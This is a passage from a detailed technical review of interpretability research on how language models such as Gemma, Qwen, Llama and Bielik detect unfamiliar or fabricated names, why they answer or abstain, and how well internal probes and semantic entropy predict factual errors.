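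The edits to the familiarity latents were probably not too weak. Raising L15/11898 by 4.6, the average gap between unknown and known names, required adding about 16 units of its decoder direction, while the same increase would change the autoencoder's reconstruction by only 4.6 units along that direction. The edits also reached their target scores, with a median error of 1.8 percent for this latent and 0.6 percent for L13/7957. An edit in another direction might reproduce the natural change better, but it would change parts of the activation that these latents' decoder directions don't describe.

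## Why a model can register an unknown name and still answer

Gemma 2 2B-IT answered about two-thirds of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, although its activations at the names partly separate those entities from known ones. The familiarity signal may lie along a direction that has little effect on whether the model abstains. Or the signal may make abstaining more likely, but not enough to outweigh other parts of the model that make answering more likely. Training also might never have taught the model to abstain when a name is unfamiliar. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different ways to get the model to abstain on unfamiliar names.

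### The angle between detecting and refusing

Galeone and colleagues compared two directions in Gemma 2 2B-IT, one that detects fabricated entities and one that produces refusals. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe at the final prompt token perfectly separated 50 questions about fabricated entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, from 50 about real ones (AUROC 1.000).

Both directions come from the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's row to the residual stream makes the model more likely to produce that token. The average row for one list of words minus the average row for another is therefore a direction that favors the first list.

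| Direction | Words it favors | Words it disfavors |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusing | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The first word of a response often indicates what will follow. "Unfortunately" tends to introduce a non-answer, and "The" tends to introduce a confident claim.

The cosine similarity between the detecting and refusing directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Galeone and colleagues also built a detecting direction without choosing any words, by subtracting the mean activation for real entities from the mean for fabricated ones. Its cosine similarity with the refusing direction was −0.06. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

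Galeone and colleagues treat 0.12 as a weak but real alignment, because the same word lists gave values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. However, the lists overlap. Both directions favor "I" and disfavor "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. If the rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give

cos = [1/5 × 1/4 × (1 + 1 − 1)] / [√(10/25) × √(8/16)] ≈ 0.11

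Real rows are not perpendicular or equal in length, but the calculation shows that the word lists could produce most of the alignment, regardless of how the model handles unfamiliar names.

The perfect AUROC is also less impressive than it sounds. The length of the name's input embedding, which is available before any layer has run, was enough to classify 83 percent of the entities correctly, so names like Norlandia evidently look unusual before the model processes them. The probe also reads the final prompt token, so the result doesn't establish that the signal is perfect at the final entity token. One attention head separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which is better evidence that the model detects more than odd spelling.

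Steering with the hand-picked detecting direction in layers 20 to 25 cut invented answers about fabricated entities from about 70 to 40 percent, without causing refusals on the 50 real ones. This direction raises the probability of words like "Unfortunately" by construction, so its success is weak evidence about the model's own familiarity signal. Steering with the direction from mean activations made the model invent more.

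### Copying the name

Galeone and colleagues suggest that a mechanism for copying the name outweighs the detection signal at the output. When they converted the layer 25 activations for the Norlandia question into token probabilities, the fragment "Nor" had a probability of about 99 percent. Removing the component along the detecting direction hardly changed that probability. For fabricated entities, the rest of the activation vector was typically about 12 times as large as that component.

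A factor of 12 is not evidence of a weak signal, though, because in 2,304 dimensions the component along a random direction is typically about √2304 = 48 times smaller than the whole vector. The detecting direction therefore accounts for more of the vector than most directions would. The imbalance was also greater for real entities, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't explain why the model invents answers specifically about fabricated ones. The model can also start with the name without inventing anything, since it could follow "Norlandia" with "is not a real country".

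### The 15-degree rotation

If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, a direction between them might both detect fabricated entities and cause abstention. Galeone and colleagues constructed one by rotating the detecting direction toward the refusing one:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_⊥

Here d_⊥ is the part of the refusing direction perpendicular to the detecting direction, scaled to length 1. At 15 degrees the weights are 0.97 and 0.26, which raises the cosine with the refusing direction from 0.12 to about 0.37.

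They tested this direction on 115 new questions. It raised abstention from 40 to 73 percent on 30 questions with obviously invented names, such as Karvistan, and from 13 to 60 percent on 30 subtler questions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" It caused one false refusal on the 55 questions about real entities.

The edit was useful, but the evidence that the rotation helped is very weak. Galeone and colleagues chose the angle by testing six, all at the same strength, on 20 fabricated and 20 real entities. Without an edit, the model abstained on 60 percent of the fabricated entities. With an edit, it abstained on 85 percent at 0 degrees, 90 percent at 15 degrees and 80 percent at 90 degrees. The other three angles gave 85 or 90 percent, so the best and worst angles differ by two questions out of 20.

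Galeone and colleagues say that this comparison is too small to identify the best angle. They then tested only the 15-degree direction on the harder questions, so the unrotated direction might have worked just as well. Adding the unrotated direction (0 degrees) raised abstention from 12 questions to 17, which is some evidence against the claim that the detecting direction can't control abstention.

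### Why perpendicular directions can still be connected

Even a cosine of exactly zero would not show that a signal lacks control, because later layers can read one direction and write another. Suppose a neuron performs the update

x ← x + max(0, d·x) r

where d is the detecting direction, r is the refusing direction, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. If d·x rises from 1 to 4, the neuron adds three more units along r. The detecting direction then has full control over the refusing direction, although their cosine is zero.

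Gemma-4-12B seems to be a real example. The cosine between Brzezinka's familiarity direction at layer 30 and refusal direction at layer 44 was −0.14, yet steering along the familiarity direction could make the model abstain on every famous athlete or answer about every obscure and fabricated one. The negative sign is expected because familiarity should work against refusal, and the value is well outside the range expected by chance. But the angle alone would not have predicted such strong control.

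The angle also doesn't predict how an unedited model behaves. In Galeone and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20, not much higher than Gemma's, but it refused every question about fabricated entities. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine can't predict whether a behavior is steerable.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) took 64 ordinary questions and replaced a real entity in each with a fictional one. They then computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at the final prompt token, without using the model's responses. Adding this difference to the activations in some middle layers of Qwen3-4B increased abstention on new questions about fictional entities, while random directions had no clear effect. It also made the model wrongly abstain more often on answerable questions.

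Itai and colleagues built a similar safety direction from harmful and harmless requests. Its cosine similarity with the fictional-entity direction was only 0.19, but steering with one affected the behavior associated with the other. In one example, Qwen3's original answer expressed doubt that the film *When We First Met* had a character called Susie Trenton. After they subtracted the safety direction, the new answer named an invented actress in the role.

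In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much closer alignment between these two kinds of refusal. They used 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had one request the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an acceptable version of each.

| Model | Direction for unknown entities | Direction for refusal | Cosine |
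|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B-IT | hand-picked words | hand-picked words | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B-IT | fabricated minus real | hand-picked words | −0.06 |
| Gemma-4-12B | famous minus obscure and fabricated | declined minus answered | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | fictional minus real | harmful minus harmless | 0.19 |
| Six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | unanswerable minus answerable | unsafe minus safe | 0.70 to 0.79 |

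The choice of prompts probably explains much of this spread. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models declined and answered as intended, so both of their directions include the general difference between being about to decline and being about to answer. Itai and colleagues selected prompts by content, regardless of how the model responded. The cosine therefore depends heavily on how researchers build the directions, so a low value is weak evidence that detection and abstention are disconnected.

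### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues studied the gap differently, by measuring how each attention head and MLP contributes to the choice between answering and abstaining. They compiled a list of 17 tokens that start an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ(x) = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among abstaining tokens)

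If the two logits are 15 and 12, the margin is 3, which favors answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full response 97.6 percent of the time.

Across ten models and three benchmarks, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. But 27 percent of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. That share ranged from 11 percent in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 percent in Gemma 3 4B. The models had useful information about whether a question was answerable, but often still favored answering.

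Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin can be split into contributions from individual components:

Δ(x) = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

where v_k is the contribution of component k, and κ covers the starting embedding and any constant terms. Suppose κ is zero, early components contribute 6 and late ones contribute −4. The total is 2, so the model answers, even though its late components favored abstention. With a late contribution of −7, it would have abstained.

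Nguyen and colleagues found that, on unanswerable questions, contributions from roughly the first 80 percent of the layers favored an answer, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it did abstain, contributions from the later layers turned sharply negative.

To find the components responsible, they gave each one an adjustable gate that scales its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates to close, and they classed the components whose gates stayed open as commitment-promoting. In another they pushed all the gates to open, and they classed the components whose gates stayed closed as abstention-promoting.

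Amplifying the abstention-promoting components by up to three times reduced wrongful answers by about a third, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32 to 42 percent. Even at extreme strengths, amplifying these components left many wrongful answers, whereas amplifying the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated wrongful abstentions. This supports the idea that the late correction is too weak.

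The labels are too simple, however. Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly led to more answers, although their label implies that it should lead to more abstentions. It turned abstentions into answers on 31.7 percent of questions and answers into abstentions on 3.4 percent. It also reduced the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average. These components apparently both favor an answer and help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

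Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to choose between answering and abstaining, based on the contributions of the identified components. It was right 81.4 percent of the time, 12.2 points better than the model's own margin, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32 to 12.7 percent. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components did hardly better than the margin, so the gain does not come from extra training alone. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses full activation vectors, averaged about 79 percent, so most of the improvement is available without knowing which components form the circuit.

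None of the three benchmarks tests familiarity with names. One contains questions that nobody can answer, such as those about unsolved problems and future events. Another provides a passage that lacks the answer, and the third omits a document needed to work it out. A model could use the same late components to abstain when asked about Wilson Brown, but the results don't show this. Running the analysis on known and unknown players would show whether an unfamiliar name strengthens the late correction.

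### Models that never abstained

The clearest evidence for a learned policy comes from models with similar familiarity signals but very different behavior. Brzezinka sampled five answers for each of 240 real and 80 fabricated Polish entities and counted the abstentions.

| Model | Probe AUROC, real vs fabricated | Abstentions on real entities | Abstentions on fabricated entities |
|---|---|---|---|
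| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |

Bielik had the strongest signal and never abstained. Gemma-4 and Qwen3 had almost equally strong signals, but Gemma-4 abstained in 62 percent of its answers about fabricated entities and Qwen3 in none, so a weak signal can't explain the difference. Qwen3 also wasn't answering because it had the facts, since it got most of its answers right for only 7 of the 240 real entities.

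Phrase matching did not produce the zeros. A language model classified all the answers about real entities and labeled 543 as abstentions, 542 of them from Gemma-4.

Gemma-4's abstentions also depended on the type of entity. It abstained in 58 percent of its answers about real athletes, 64 percent for writers and 52 percent for musicians, but only 3 percent for cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies. That seems plausible, but the questions may also differ in difficulty. A model can safely describe an obscure city as "a city in Poland," but it needs more specific facts to say who an obscure writer is.

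These rates are for one-sentence answers in Polish, and Brzezinka turned off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-4B expressed doubt in the Susie Trenton example, where the question was in English and reasoning was on. The older Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 40 percent of Galeone and colleagues' questions about fabricated entities. Qwen models can therefore abstain, though Qwen3-14B did not in this test.

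A better familiarity signal does not by itself make a model abstain. Further training on Polish text made PLLuM's familiarity scores follow fame more closely, but PLLuM still answered every question. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to abstain by default in conversation, and may have learned a very different policy in training.

### How training changes abstention

If abstention is a learned policy, training should be able to change it without creating or destroying the underlying signal. The effect of instruction tuning on Gemma 2 2B fits this. In the base model, real entities scored 23 units higher than fabricated ones on Galeone and colleagues' detecting direction. After instruction tuning, fabricated entities scored 50 units higher than real ones. The direction hardly changed, because tuning left the relevant rows of the output matrix almost untouched. Tuning apparently moved the activations for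 fabricated entities toward words that introduce a cautious response.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested models on many kinds of unanswerable question, reports that post-training generally increased appropriate abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary context. One stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced appropriate abstention. This result is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that models learn to guess when abstention earns nothing.

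Ordinary fine-tuning can also undo abstention. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a question-answering dataset. The model then made up many more answers to unanswerable questions, yet a probe trained before fine-tuning was still good at separating answerable from unanswerable questions afterward. The model also regained much of its lost abstention after only 60 training steps, which suggests that it did not have to relearn the distinction.

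Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite in *SEAT*. When they taught Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B new facts with full fine-tuning, the models stopped abstaining on questions they could not answer. Asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025, which was after its training data ended, the original Llama model said it had no information, but one fine-tuned version answered "Ringo Starr". After fine-tuning, a plot of final-layer activations no longer showed a separation between supported and unsupported questions.

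The two findings may be compatible. The plot shows only the main directions of variation from a reference dataset, and a probe could still find the distinction in another direction or an earlier layer. The training data also differed. Shen and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about people and events they had not seen before, which may have directly taught them to answer questions about unfamiliar names.

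Their remedy fits that explanation. They froze most parameters and made a copy of each training question with a fictitious name substituted for the real one. A penalty kept the model's responses to these copies close to its responses before training. After training, human judges rated at least 95 percent of Llama's responses and at least 99 percent of Qwen's as acknowledging a lack of knowledge. Both models still learned nearly all the new facts.

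Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could have answered, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes. The results of Shi and colleagues on non-existent concepts show how large the problem can be. They report two measures: the gap between abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, and F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model catches with the share of its abstentions that are justified. If u and a are the abstention rates on equal numbers of unanswerable and answerable questions, then

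F1 = 2u / (1 + u + a)

This equation and the gap, u − a, together determine both rates. The table gives the rates implied by the published figures, assuming equal numbers of each kind of question.

| Training after the original fine-tuning | Abstention, non-existent concepts | Abstention, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 10% |
| Refusal-aware instruction tuning | 98% | 89% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 98% | 83% |
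| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | 89% | 65% |
| Restoring selected neurons | 82% | 46% |

Refusal-aware tuning, which trains a model on examples of when to abstain, made the model decline almost everything. Its F1 rose from 35 to 68, but declining every question would score 67. Shi and colleagues' own method did better by restoring selected neurons to their pre-fine-tuning values, with some adjustments. Its results still imply that the model abstains on nearly half the answerable questions.

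Training can reduce invented answers without making a model abstain more often on known questions. On the entity questions collected by Ferrando and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised abstention on known questions from 8.9 to 17.7 percent, while their own single-layer training reduced it slightly. With the single-layer method, invented answers became rarer as the activations for known and unknown questions moved apart, so this training seems to sharpen the signal as well as change how the model responds to it.

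A model that learns to abstain on one set of questions may not abstain on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned through instruction tuning did not generalize well across subjects and models. Gemma-4's caution about people but not cities could be an example of this. Applying the installation and removal tests before and after abstention training would show whether models learn to use the familiarity signal or only to be careful with certain kinds of question.

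## How well the signal predicts factual errors before an answer

A signal could predict a model's mistakes even if it has little effect on the model's behavior. A system could use that prediction to look up the fact or abstain before the model writes anything false.

"Hallucination detection" can mean predicting whether an entity is real, whether the model will abstain, or whether its answer will be wrong. The earlier examples with Gemma 2 2B show why these need separate tests. LeBron James and Leo Barnhorst are both real players, but the model recalls facts about James and invents a birthplace for Barnhorst. Wilson Brown is fabricated, and the model abstains, so there is no wrong answer to predict. A perfect detector of fabricated names would flag only Brown and miss Barnhorst, the only one of the three about whom the model makes something up.

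### One score for ten questions

When the request comes after the name, a score from the name's last token is the same for every question about that entity. If a model answers seven of ten questions about a player correctly, all ten questions have the same score. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is therefore a tie, and the AUROC for that player is exactly 0.5.

The score can still help to compare players. Suppose the model answers nine of ten questions correctly about a famous player and three of ten about an obscure one, and the obscure player has the higher unfamiliarity score. There are 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones, which gives 96 pairs:

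- In 63 pairs, the wrong answer is about the obscure player and the right one is about the famous player, so the wrong answer scores higher.
- In 30 pairs, both answers are about the same player, so they tie.
- In 3 pairs, the wrong answer is about the famous player and the right one is about the obscure player, so the wrong answer scores lower.

The AUROC is (63 + 15) / 96 = 0.81. No score that depends only on the name can do better here, even if it perfectly measures how much the model knows about each player. The maximum AUROC approaches 1 only if the model gets nearly everything right about some entities and nearly everything wrong about the others. Real models often don't behave this way. In Tamoyan and colleagues' dataset, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact and missed at least one other for about half of the entities.

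KEEN also uses only the name, but it predicts the share of questions the model answers correctly, so its moderate correlations don't conflict with this limit.

The limit doesn't apply to scores from the final prompt token, or to prompts that put the request before the name, such as "The name of the father of Barack Obama is".

### An uncertainty latent after the question

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of upcoming errors in Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model with 18 layers. They took activations from layer 13 at a token after the question and just before the answer. They left out questions on which the model abstained, so the task was to separate right answers from wrong ones.

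For each autoencoder latent, they compared its average activation before right and wrong answers:

t = (mean before right answers − mean before wrong answers) / √(s²_right / n_right + s²_wrong / n_wrong)

Here s² is the variance of the activations in each group and n is the number of answers. A large t means the averages differ by much more than random variation would produce. The paper then applies the max-min rule from the search for familiarity latents, using only movies, cities and songs because the model abstained on almost every question about players.

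On test questions, the chosen latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. Che and Li measured a similar AUROC of 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent, but for separating known from unknown names. With a threshold chosen on validation data, the uncertainty latent reached an F1 of 72. Always predicting an error would score 67 if half the answers were wrong.

The latent may represent uncertainty in general, since it doesn't seem to be specific to names. In web text, it is active where information is missing or undisclosed, such as in a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in Gemma 2 9B IT.

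A supervised probe can also use the whole question. Brzezinka cites *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, 2025), which trained linear probes on questions alone to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. Such a probe can score two questions about the same person differently, and it is trained directly to predict errors. Familiarity probes are trained on labels for names, so any ability to predict errors is incidental.

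### Real names and wrong answers

Brzezinka tested the familiarity probe on two targets, using the same 240 real and 80 fabricated Polish entities as in the abstention count. The probe took activations from the final prompt token. To measure errors, Brzezinka had a language model judge the five sampled answers about each real entity, and counted an entity as wrong if most of its answers were wrong.

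The comparison included semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Another language model sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all five answers agree, the result is 0. If three agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, it is 0.95. If all five differ, it is 1.61. A model that invents a new career each time gets a high score, but one that repeats the same false career gets a score of 0.

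The table gives AUROCs for three models. The last row shows how few real entities each model mostly answered correctly. The Bielik count is calculated from the model's published error rate.

| | Bielik-11B | PLLuM-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe, real vs fabricated | 0.934 | 0.903 | 0.859 |
| Familiarity probe, wrong vs right | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.914 |
| Semantic entropy, real vs fabricated | 0.750 | 0.585 | 0.480 |
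| Semantic entropy, wrong vs right | 0.805 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| First-token entropy, wrong vs right | 0.661 | 0.629 | 0.441 |
| Entities answered correctly | about 51 of 240 | 25 of 240 | 7 of 240 |

How well a method detects fabricated entities is a poor guide to how well it predicts factual errors. In Qwen3, semantic entropy does no better than chance at separating real from fabricated entities but predicts errors fairly well. The familiarity probe detects fabricated names best in Bielik but predicts errors best in Qwen3.

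That figure of 0.914 is based on seven entities. If the probe had ranked one of them last instead of first, the AUROC would have been 1/7, or 0.14, lower. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.80 to 0.99. The difference between the best and second-best predictors of errors was not statistically significant in any of the models, so the table doesn't show whether semantic entropy or the probe is better.

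The dataset also avoids the limit on scores that depend only on the name, because it has just one question per entity, about who or what the entity is. The probe could do well by separating obscure entities from famous ones, since Bielik's accuracy rose from 6 percent in the least popular tenth of entities to 68 percent in the most popular tenth. A test with ten questions about each person would probably be harder for the probe.

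### Why Gemma-4 scored below chance

For Gemma-4-12B, the same probe reached 0.871 on real versus fabricated entities but 0.409 on wrong versus right answers. Brzezinka traced the second figure to how the judge treated abstentions. Taken literally, it would mean the model makes more mistakes about familiar entities.

Gemma-4 was the only model in the test that abstained, mostly on unfamiliar names. The judge usually marked abstentions as correct. Brzezinka reports that it did so about 88 percent of the time, but another count in the same paper gives 327 of 543, or 60 percent. With either figure, many of the names with the highest unfamiliarity scores were placed in the "correct" group.

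Counting abstentions as correct can reverse the result. Suppose four names have unfamiliarity scores of 1, 2, 8 and 9. The model answers correctly about the first, answers incorrectly about the second, and abstains on the other two. If abstentions count as correct, the wrong answer scores higher than only one of the three "correct" ones, so the AUROC is 0.33. Excluding abstentions leaves one correct answer and one wrong answer, and the wrong one has the higher score, so the AUROC is 1.

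However, leaving out Gemma-4's abstentions doesn't produce a usable estimate. The model's answers were mostly correct for only 13 of the 149 remaining entities, which Brzezinka considers too few. The 0.409 is therefore not evidence that higher familiarity predicts more errors, but there is also no good evidence that familiarity predicts errors in Gemma-4 at all.

The same problem affects other detectors in the opposite direction. Semantic entropy reached 0.761 on Gemma-4, but some of that apparent success probably comes from detecting abstentions. Abstentions tend to have the same meaning, so they get low entropy, and the judge marks most of them as correct.

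### Cost and selective answering

The familiarity probe uses the single pass through the prompt that the model already makes to answer the question. Semantic entropy needs five answers and a call to another model to group them. Because the answers must be generated first, it can't be used to decide whether the model should start answering, although a system could still use it to withhold the answer from the user.

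To compare the two in use, Brzezinka measured how well each score selects questions for the model to answer. The procedure sorts the questions from safest to riskiest and lets the model answer only the safest k. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over every possible cutoff:

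AURC = (1/N) Σ (wrong answers among the k safest questions) / k, for k from 1 to N

If the order is right, wrong, right, wrong, the risks are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the AURC is 0.33. A lower AURC is better. On average, a random order gives an AURC equal to the overall error rate.

A perfect order can't reach zero, because at full coverage the model still has to answer everything. If R of the N questions have right answers, the best possible value is

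AURC = 1 − (R/N) × [1 + 1/(R+1) + 1/(R+2) + … + 1/N]

The table compares the published results with this limit. The 320 entities include the 80 fabricated ones, about which any answer counts as wrong.

| Model | Random order | Familiarity probe | Semantic entropy | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.549 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.922 | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.978 | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.896 |

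In Bielik, both methods produce rankings about halfway between random and perfect. Semantic entropy does better in PLLuM, and the probe in Qwen3. Averaged over the three models, the AURC is 0.825 for the probe and 0.817 for semantic entropy, so the probe is nearly as good and takes much less compute.

Brzezinka's average over all four models favors semantic entropy by more, 0.797 to 0.708. Almost all of the difference comes from Gemma-4, where the judge's treatment of abstentions distorts the result. When Brzezinka excluded those abstentions, no method was useful for Gemma-4. But a quarter of the entities in this test are fabricated, which favors a probe trained to detect fabricated names. Real users probably ask about invented people much less often.

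The probe's output is also a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is correct. Brzezinka calibrated it to the probability that an entity is real, and the gap between that probability and the actual rate of correct answers averaged 0.41 to 0.64, depending on the model. Recalibrating the scores on answer errors cut the gap to at most 0.063. This improvement means little when nearly every answer is wrong, because always predicting the average error rate would also leave almost no gap.

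### Errors about familiar entities

Even the smallest Bielik model has a strong familiarity signal for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, but a small model may still generate the false claim that he won a world championship. In the earlier Bielik study, Brzezinka tested whether activations could predict such errors among 42 famous athletes. The study counted the answers about an athlete as correct if all five samples passed a lenient check.

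A probe trained on these labels gave inconsistent results, with an AUROC of 0.762 in the 4.5B model, 0.706 in the 7B model and 0.929 in the 11B model, where only nine athletes were in the wrong group. These figures are inflated because they come from the best layer for each model. In a comparison with 84 names, the best layer's AUROC still exceeded about 0.73 one time in twenty when the labels were shuffled at random. Chance results should be even more extreme with 42 names. Brzezinka calls the 0.929 suggestive and concludes that the study found no reliable signal of correctness among the famous athletes.

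The same study reports higher AUROCs for semantic entropy, 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models, but these aren't comparable with the figures for famous athletes. Brzezinka computed the semantic entropy figures over all 126 athletes, including the obscure and fabricated ones, about whom the models are almost always wrong. Errors are easier to find in that full set than among famous athletes alone.

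Cheang and colleagues offer a clearer explanation for the difficulty. They built two detectors for errors in Llama 3 8B, one for associated errors, which draw on what the model has learned about the person, and one for unassociated errors. They trained each detector on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested it on 200 of each.

| Signal | Unassociated errors vs right answers | Associated errors vs right answers |
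|---|---|---|
| Probe at the final entity token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe at the final prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal detects unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, and much less whether the recalled fact answers the question. For example, an association between Obama and Chicago could lead a model to say correctly that he taught law there or incorrectly that he was born there.

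In all of their prompts, the request for a father, mother, spouse or birth date comes before the name. Scores at the final entity token could therefore reflect the request, so the weak result for associated errors isn't due to the scores being fixed by the name alone. This word order may also explain why waiting until the final prompt token helped so little. The benefit could be larger when the request follows the name.

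Pageview counts, which are public and need no access to the model, reached 0.87 on unassociated errors, compared with 0.91 for the probe at the name. Much of the probe's success could therefore come from fame or from exposure in the training data, which is another reason for caution.

A detector's overall AUROC depends on the mix of errors. If a share w of the errors are associated, then

AUROC = w × AUROC(associated) + (1 − w) × AUROC(unassociated)

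A detector that matched both figures for the final entity token would score 0.87 with 16 percent associated errors, the share in Llama's answers, and 0.78 with an equal mix. A dataset of more famous people could therefore make the same detector look considerably worse.

Training the model to decline questions it would get wrong has the same problem. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, it declined 82 percent of new ones. It also declined 28 percent of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly, so the training did not help it separate these two groups. Training it on questions that led to associated errors raised the refusal rate for such questions to only 33 percent.

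### Errors despite knowledge

A model can also get a fact wrong even when it can recall that fact in other contexts. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases by asking three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every question six times. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time, then changed the text around them.

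Between 4 and 24 percent of the answers became wrong. The highest rates came from prompts that included false answers to other questions, but some errors appeared even when the added text was an instruction to be accurate. With such an instruction, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the arctic fox.

The question and its subject stayed the same, so fame can't explain why an answer changed from right to wrong. The errors also differed between models. In any pair of models, both consistently answered correctly about 60 to 80 percent of the questions that at least one did. On those shared questions, their errors overlapped by only 10 to 36 percent. If fame determined these errors, the models should have made more of the same ones.

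Simhi and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict these errors from activations at the last token of the question. They report promising results, so activations before the answer can help predict errors. But the prompts in the main test contained false answers, and the classifiers may partly have learned how the model reacts to such prompts. A better test would apply the classifiers to errors the model makes without false answers in the prompt.

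How common these errors appear depends on what counts as knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats a fact as accessible if any tested wording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, while Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six. If attempts are independent, a model with a 90 percent chance of answering correctly would get all six right only 53 percent of the time, while a model with a 10 percent chance would get at least one right 47 percent of the time. The lenient rule therefore classifies many more errors as failures to use knowledge.

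Models also make some of these errors with high certainty. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 9 to 43 percent for cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer despite having the correct knowledge. In the same study, some methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but did especially badly on these cases. Semantic entropy would probably miss many of them too, because a model that is certain tends to give the same answer each time.

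### Sending unfamiliar names to retrieval

Brzezinka suggests using the familiarity signal as a gate, so that the model answers questions about familiar names from memory and the system looks up the rest. How well this works depends on how often the model is wrong and which errors it makes.

In Llama 3 8B, Cheang and colleagues' detector at the final prompt token caught 86.7 percent of unassociated errors and falsely flagged 7.5 percent of right answers, at a threshold of 0.5. For a rough calculation, we can assume it also flags 7.5 percent of associated errors. This is consistent with the refusal training, in which the model declined questions that led to associated errors and right answers at nearly the same rate.

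The first two columns of the table use the mix of answers that Cheang and colleagues found for the least and most popular people. The third uses a made-up mix for a stronger model.

| Per 1,000 questions | Least popular | Most popular | Stronger model (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 520 | 900 |
| Unassociated errors | 940 | 340 | 30 |
| Associated errors | 10 | 140 | 70 |
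| Errors sent to retrieval | 816 | 305 | 31 |
| False alarms | 4 | 39 | 68 |
| Missed errors | 134 | 175 | 69 |
| Error rate without the gate | 95% | 48% | 10% |
| Error rate of answers from memory, with the gate | 74% | 27% | 8% |

For the least popular people, the gate is almost always right when it sends a question to retrieval. But the model answers so few questions about them correctly without retrieval that three-quarters of the answers the gate lets through are still wrong. It would be better to look up every question about these people.

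The gate is more useful for popular people, where it cuts the error rate from 48 to 27 percent with few false alarms. About 130 of the 175 errors it misses are associated errors. A lower threshold would catch more unassociated errors, but it couldn't catch many more associated ones without also flagging many right answers.

With the stronger model, more than two-thirds of the questions sent to retrieval are false alarms. The detector is as accurate as before, but there are many more right answers for it to flag by mistake. The error rate falls only from 10 to 8 percent.

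False alarms matter less for retrieval than for abstention. An unnecessary search adds delay and expense, but the user can still get the right answer. If the system abstained, the user would lose 68 right answers to avoid 31 wrong ones. The calculation assumes the same detection rates at every level of popularity, which is unlikely to be exactly true, and it ignores errors in the retrieved text.

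### Scoring entities as the model writes them

A detector can use more information once the model has started its answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. The probes are meant to detect invented names, dates and citations in the answer, not unfamiliar names in the question.

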